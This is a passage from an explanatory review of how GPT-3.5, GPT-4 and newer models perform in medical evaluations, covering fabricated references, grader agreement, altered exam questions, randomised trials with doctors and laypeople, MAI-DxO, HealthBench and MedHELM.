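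GPT-3.5 invented 55 of 139 references (39.6%) and GPT-4 invented 34 of 119 (28.6%). The paper's P value of less than .001 comes from a comparison that also included Google's Bard, which invented 91%. A simple test of the two GPT models alone gives a P value of about .06, so this study does not firmly establish that GPT-4 was better. GPT-4 named 15 of the 109 trials cited in the original reviews, and GPT-3.5 named 13.

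Walters and Wilder found a much larger difference. *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* reports that they had the models write 84 short literature reviews and checked all 636 references. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Of the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained errors. So about 26% of all GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were both real and correct.

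GPT-4's 18% rate of invented references is much lower than GPT-3.5's 55%, but it is still too high for a reference list that nobody checks. If each reference independently has an 18% chance of being invented, a list of ten has an 86% chance of containing at least one invented reference. The user doesn't know which references are invented and has to look up all ten, as with GPT-3.5. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that in some situations an invented citation in a manuscript could count as misconduct under US federal rules.

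Newer models still invent references, and how often they do so seems to depend largely on whether they can search the web. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, switched search off and asked for ten references on each of ten topics in the intensive care of brain injuries and diseases. In March 2026, GPT-5.3 invented 27 of its 100 references, and 69 had some kind of error. That is close to GPT-4's rate in the shoulder study, although the topics and definitions differ.

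In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT-5 could search the web when answering questions on orthopaedics. It invented 7.1% of its 2,736 references, and only 49% of them were correct in every detail. Every reference was fully correct in just 28 of 350 answers. *Trust, truth and transparency* tested nine AI models on surgical information. Five of them, including ChatGPT-5 Think, invented no references, while Grok 3 invented 34% of its references.

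High exam scores don't show that a model's references are reliable. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 reached expert level on a postgraduate orthopaedic exam, but that a third of the references it gave for its answers were invented or misrepresented.

A recently published study may have tested an older model. Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* that 70% of ChatGPT's citations were invented. The paper appeared in October 2026, but the librarians ran the searches in August and September 2024, and several recorded the model as GPT-4o mini. OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, produced no invented citations in the same tests.

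### What human graders add and how they can mislead

Software can compare a tumour's diameter with an answer key, but a person has to judge how serious an error in a summary is, and a simple count would treat all errors alike. In the emergency department study, a senior physician scored each of GPT-4's errors for potential harm on a scale from 0 to 7. The average was 0.57, but one hallucination scored 6 because GPT-4 had filled a gap in the note by writing that the patient's vertigo was probably due to a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine.

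Graders who know which model wrote a text may be more lenient with the one they expect to be better. Seifi and Seyfi avoided this by removing the models' names and shuffling the references. Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) also hid the names from the dermatologist who rated three chatbots' answers to patients' questions about rosacea, a chronic skin condition. Williams and colleagues do not report hiding the models' names. Knowing the model could have affected which omissions their reviewers considered relevant, though it would have had less effect on whether they judged a statement to contradict the note. Hiding the names might not have been enough, because reviewers could have recognized GPT-3.5 by its longer summaries.

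Length also affects the score directly. Graders who rate overall quality may mistake a longer answer for a more thorough one, but when graders count errors, a longer text is likely to contain more of them. GPT-3.5's emergency summaries were 1.57 times as long as GPT-4's. If GPT-4 had written that much and hallucinated at the same rate per word, about 57% of its summaries would have contained a hallucination, close to GPT-3.5's 64%. Most of the gap in hallucinations may therefore come from length. By the same calculation, the share of GPT-4's summaries with an inaccuracy would rise only from 10% to 15%, well below GPT-3.5's 36%, so GPT-4 does seem to have reported the facts in the note more accurately.

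Fluent writing can mislead graders too, especially those who don't check the facts. Ettien and colleagues found that every invented citation had a relevant-looking title. A grader who read the lists without looking up the citations would have given the invented ones good marks.

Graders also disagree with each other. The simplest measure is the share of judgements on which they agree, but this can be high by chance if errors are rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

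κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two graders. It is 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for three or more graders. In October 2026, *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* reported a kappa of 0.84 between two reviewers who looked for hallucinations in answers about heart failure. The reviewers found hallucinations in 5.6% to 14.8% of answers, depending on the chatbot, and in 7.4% of ChatGPT's.

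| Study | What people judged | Graders per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattarai and colleagues | Cancer details in notes | 2 | κ = 0.68 to 1.00 |
| *Comparison of Prompt Engineering and Fine-Tuning Strategies in Large Language Models* | Metastatic cancer in discharge summaries | 3 | 94%, Fleiss' κ = 0.87 |
| Williams and colleagues | Errors in emergency summaries | 2 | 92% to 96% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | Accuracy of references | 2 | κ = 0.91 |
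| *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* | Hallucinations in answers on heart failure | 2 | κ = 0.84 |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Accuracy of references | 1 | not measurable |
| Uçar and colleagues | Accuracy and quality of answers on rosacea | 1 | not measurable |

The 92% to 96% agreement on the emergency summaries is less impressive than it looks. Williams and colleagues' published test statistic implies that they calculated it over ten sections of each of the 200 summaries, and most sections had no error. For omissions, the reviewers agreed 91.9% of the time, and the final count for GPT-4 was 64 omissions in 1,000 sections. If each reviewer had marked 6.4% of sections at random, they would have agreed on 88% of them (0.936² + 0.064²). Kappa would then be only about 0.32. It would be higher if the reviewers at first marked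 more omissions than they kept after discussion. Even so, two other doctors could well have arrived at a different count.

Checking whether a paper exists takes much less judgment than rating quality, which helps explain the kappa of 0.91 for references. Having a single grader therefore matters more in the study by Uçar and colleagues, which had only one dermatologist, than in the study by Bernstein and colleagues, where one student checked each reference.

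## Altered questions and trials with users: whether higher scores carry over

GPT-4's higher scores suggest that it would also be more useful in medical care, but this inference depends on three assumptions. The first is that the scores reflect medical skill and not just a good fit to the test. The second is that this skill extends to patients whose problems nobody has summarised in a paragraph. The third is that doctors and patients get the better answers out of the model and act on them. Researchers have tested all three, though mostly with newer models or with GPT-4 alone.

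### Replacing the right answer with "none of the other answers"

Exam scores were already a doubtful measure of skill, because the models answered questions about images they never received and may have seen some questions in training. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this by replacing the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models then answered those 68 questions in their original and altered forms, with chain-of-thought prompts.

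The team argued that a model that reasons through a case should do about as well on the altered questions as on the originals, because the medicine had not changed, but all six models did worse on the altered ones.

| Model | Original | Altered | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
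| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The middle three rows are uncertain because the paper refers to the models by number, and its text and table give different drops for models 3, 4 and 5. The rows above follow the text, which is consistent with a note that the paper's table is sorted by size of drop. If that table kept the original numbering instead, GPT-4o fell by 37 points, not 26.

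The limits of the published confidence intervals all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 74, not 68, so the intervals probably come from an earlier version of the test set. DeepSeek-R1's drop is only six questions. By McNemar's test, it is significant only if at most one answer changed from wrong to right.

One objection is that the altered questions are harder for people too. A candidate can answer the original version by choosing whichever option looks best, but has to be sure that every remaining option is wrong to answer the altered one. A doctor who judges each wrong option correctly 90% of the time would reject all four wrong options in only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of cases, but might still pick the right answer from the original list almost every time. Many exam questions also ask for the "most likely" diagnosis or the "best" next step, and the second-best option can be defensible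 once the best one is removed. That may be why 32 of the 100 questions failed the clinician's check.

No people took the altered test, so nobody knows how far doctors' scores would have fallen. Without that figure, it is unclear how much of the drop in the models' scores came from their reliance on familiar patterns and how much came from the questions becoming harder.

But the objection does not explain the differences between models, since all six got the same harder questions. Two models each answered 63 of the original questions correctly, but on the altered versions one got 57 right and the other 40. The two models built to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. The range of scores also grew from 15 points to 41, so there were large differences between the models that did not show on the ordinary questions. Bedi and colleagues tested neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5, and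 the gap between those two could have grown or shrunk on altered questions.

### Doctors with and without GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomised trial with 50 US doctors in November and December 2023. All the doctors could use their usual sources, such as Google and the reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so the model is very unlikely to have seen them in training.

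For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses and the findings for and against each. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The researchers also gave each case to GPT-4 three times themselves and mixed its answers in with the doctors'.

| Who answered | Median score |
|---|---|
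| Doctors with usual sources | 74% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 as well | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than doctors without it (95% interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it (interval 2 to 30). If all of that advantage had carried over, the doctors with GPT-4 would also have scored about 16 points higher, which is twice the upper end of their interval.

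The researchers had chat records for 22 of the 25 doctors in the GPT-4 group, and all 22 had used the chatbot. But 14 of the 25 had previously used such tools less than once a month or not at all, and the trial gave the doctors no training. The researchers, by contrast, had refined their own prompt over several rounds. Goh and colleagues suggest that training doctors in prompting, or building prompts into hospital software, might have helped. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a later trial that took up this idea, using a custom GPT-4 with standing instructions to work through a case with the doctor.

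Doctors may also have stuck to their first impression or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, lists these explanations along with poor prompting and notes that the trial tested none of them.

The scoring may also explain part of the difference. Listing findings for and against the three diagnoses could earn up to 12 points per case, while the final diagnosis could earn only 2, and missing answers earned nothing. The doctors spent about nine minutes on a typical case and may have left out findings they knew about, whereas a model can fill in every field in seconds. Some of GPT-4's lead could come from fuller written answers rather than better diagnoses. Its 92% score is also based on only 18 answers.

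Clinicians had selected and summarised the facts in every case. Goh and colleagues warn that the result does not support letting a model diagnose without a doctor, because the trial did not test whether the model could question a patient or work out which details matter.

### Members of the public judging symptoms

Patients often need to decide whether to go to an emergency department, see a doctor or treat themselves at home, which is called self-triage. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether advice from ChatGPT improves these decisions. In March 2024, they recruited 600 people in Germany without medical training. Each person read a real patient's written description of symptoms, chose one of the three levels of care, saw advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom-checking app Ada, and chose again.

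ChatGPT's advice made no difference to overall accuracy, which was 54.8% before and 54.2% after. With Ada, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%.

The flat total for ChatGPT hides two opposite changes. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages.

| Correct level of care | People | Right before ChatGPT's advice | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 22 | 15 | 20 |
| See a doctor | 154 | 129 | 132 |
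| Self-care | 123 | 20 | 10 |
| All | 299 | 164 | 162 |

After seeing the advice, people recognised a few more emergencies, but only half as many as before correctly chose to stay at home. Most people (83%) kept their first choice. Of the 50 who changed it, 39 switched to more urgent care. Ada's advantage came mainly from the self-care cases, where right answers rose from 16 to 45 out of 122.

Accuracy counts an unnecessary appointment and a missed heart attack as equal mistakes, although the first is usually less harmful. ChatGPT's cautious advice might therefore be safer for the individual than the flat score suggests, but create more work for doctors. However, the improvement on emergencies was not statistically significant, as only 22 people had an emergency case.

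Interviews with another 24 people suggest why advice can push people toward a doctor. When the answer contained too much information or contradicted what they already believed, some participants stopped weighing it and chose more urgent care. One had been fairly sure the symptoms were not urgent, but became confused when ChatGPT listed the worst possible causes first.

The published counts cannot be right, so they don't show how often people rejected correct advice. According to the paper, 170 people in the Ada group started with a wrong choice and then received correct advice, but only 141 people in that group had started with a wrong choice.

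In the main trial, the researchers sent ChatGPT one standard question containing the full description and showed participants the reply, rather than letting them chat with the model. This ruled out a common error, in which a patient leaves out an important symptom, but it also prevented ChatGPT from asking questions. A related 2025 review, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, concludes that language models of the time did not help people who were unsure whether they needed any medical attention.

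### Why these trials do not measure the gap

Neither trial compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. Goh and colleagues tested only GPT-4, and Kopka and colleagues refer to the model in their methods section only as "ChatGPT", which in March 2024 could have meant either model. The trials show that a model's own score can be a poor guide to how much it helps people, but they do not show how much less GPT-3.5 would have helped.

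That would have been hard to measure, by a rough calculation. In the trial with doctors, about one-eighth of GPT-4's 16-point advantage carried over. If one-eighth of the 23-point gap on licensing exams had also carried over, doctors with GPT-4 would have scored about 3 points higher than doctors with GPT-3.5. Goh and colleagues chose 50 doctors because that was enough to detect a difference of 8 points. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of doctors needed, so detecting 3 points would take about seven times as many, or some 350.

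The true difference could also have been larger than that. A weaker model gives fewer good suggestions and more bad ones, and a doctor who follows the bad ones could do worse than with no model at all. GPT-3.5 was highly confident in its wrong answers, which would have made them harder to spot. A direct trial is no longer practical because both models have been retired.

### A trial in which GPT-4 helped

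Doctors did benefit from GPT-4 in a similar trial, run at the same three medical centres from November 2023 to April 2024 and reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*. In this trial, 92 doctors answered open questions about five cases. The questions were about what to do for the patient, such as how to treat or follow up a condition, and often had no single right answer. Experts had agreed on the scoring rules beforehand. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored about 6 points higher on average than those with only their usual sources.

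This result is consistent with the trial on diagnosis, whose interval of −4 to 8 points includes a benefit of 6. GPT-4 may have helped by a similar amount in both trials, with the smaller one unable to detect it. Or it may have been more useful for management than for diagnosis, because a good management answer covers many considerations and a chatbot's list can remind a doctor of one. The two trials used different cases and scoring rules, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

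### MAI-DxO and cases that unfold step by step

Doctors have to find the facts that an exam question supplies. This difference still mattered for models much newer than GPT-4. *LLMs Fall Short on Clinical Reasoning Tasks* describes a 2026 study that tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, on 29 standard cases presented in stages. According to Technology Networks' *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, all the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had the full information, but did poorly at earlier steps, such as listing possible diagnoses to test.

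Microsoft built a system, MAI-DxO, for those earlier steps. It starts with limited information about a simulated patient and must ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), published alongside a paper in *Science* in October, that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

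MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another picks up to three tests per round, a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches the cost, and a fifth checks the work. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) recounts a case from the paper in which a patient had repeated falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve problems and never found the cause. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to earlier stomach surgery and a diet low in fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

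MAI-DxO is the best evidence here that stronger models keep their advantage when the task moves from answering questions to deciding what to ask, which is closer to a doctor's work. The researchers ran it with models from several companies and got the best results with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that, according to the study's data, much of the improvement came from the underlying models, and the five roles added to it.

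The comparison with doctors is less clear. The physicians were generalists, and specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult. Access to reference materials also mattered. According to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, physicians got 22% without them, so looking things up added 14 points. On the emergency cases, which are closer to everyday work, MAI-DxO led by 33 points instead of 47.

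MAI-DxO also worked alone. Its result can be compared with the 92% that GPT-4 scored by itself, but not with the 76% scored by doctors using GPT-4, so it does not show whether doctors would do better with the system. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation also did not measure what happened to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, one of the hospitals in the trials of GPT-4.

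### HealthBench and MedHELM

Newer test collections try to cover more of medical work than exams do. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests whether a model can explain and advise, not just pick a multiple-choice answer. The model writes one free-text reply in each of 5,000 health conversations, and physicians wrote the criteria for scoring the replies.

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) is broader. It starts from a list of 121 tasks that 29 clinicians reviewed, from planning treatment to assigning billing codes, and covers them with 37 sets of questions and documents. Twelve of the 13 newly created sets use real patient records, which appear in only 5% of evaluations of language models in healthcare. The developers keep 14 of the 37 private, partly so that they don't end up in training data.

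The paper compares nine models from 2024 and early 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did best, each winning 66% of its head-to-head comparisons. GPT-4o, the model in the group most closely related to GPT-4, won 58%. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Kind of task | Lowest model | GPT-4o | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
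| Writing clinical notes | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Help with medical research | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Clinical decision support | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Administration and workflow | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The models seem to be weakest at administration, but some of the difference between the rows may come from the scoring methods. MedHELM scores administration by exact match or F1. For clinical notes, a jury of three language models rates each text for accuracy, completeness and clarity, so an imperfect note can still get a decent mark, whereas a billing code is either right or wrong.

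The jury also needs more checking. Twenty clinicians rated 56 of the same texts, which came from only two of the 13 sets with free-text answers. The developers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when ratings agree perfectly. The jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, slightly above the clinicians' agreement with each other (0.43). But BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference text, agreed with the clinicians almost as well (0.44).

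MedHELM also includes MedQA, but in version 4.0.0, which covers 13 models, Stanford AIMS's *MedHELM MedQA* marks that part as saturated, meaning it is so easy that it doesn't separate the best models.

HealthBench and MedHELM still test a model without a user. The MedHELM paper criticises HealthBench for this, since a doctor working with an assistant would ask follow-up questions and correct it. It also argues that HealthBench's criteria favour exhaustive, cautious replies. The paper was promoting a rival test, but the trial with ChatGPT and Ada gives some support to this criticism. A reply that lists every serious cause and recommends seeing a doctor could score well and still send someone to a clinic unnecessarily.

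MedHELM's developers acknowledge that it does not systematically measure calibration, and that the human scores available for some of its parts come from separate studies with different rules. Looking at clinical AI more broadly, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that nearly half of studies still use simulated scenarios instead of real patient data, and that strong model performance has not consistently led to real-world clinical impact.
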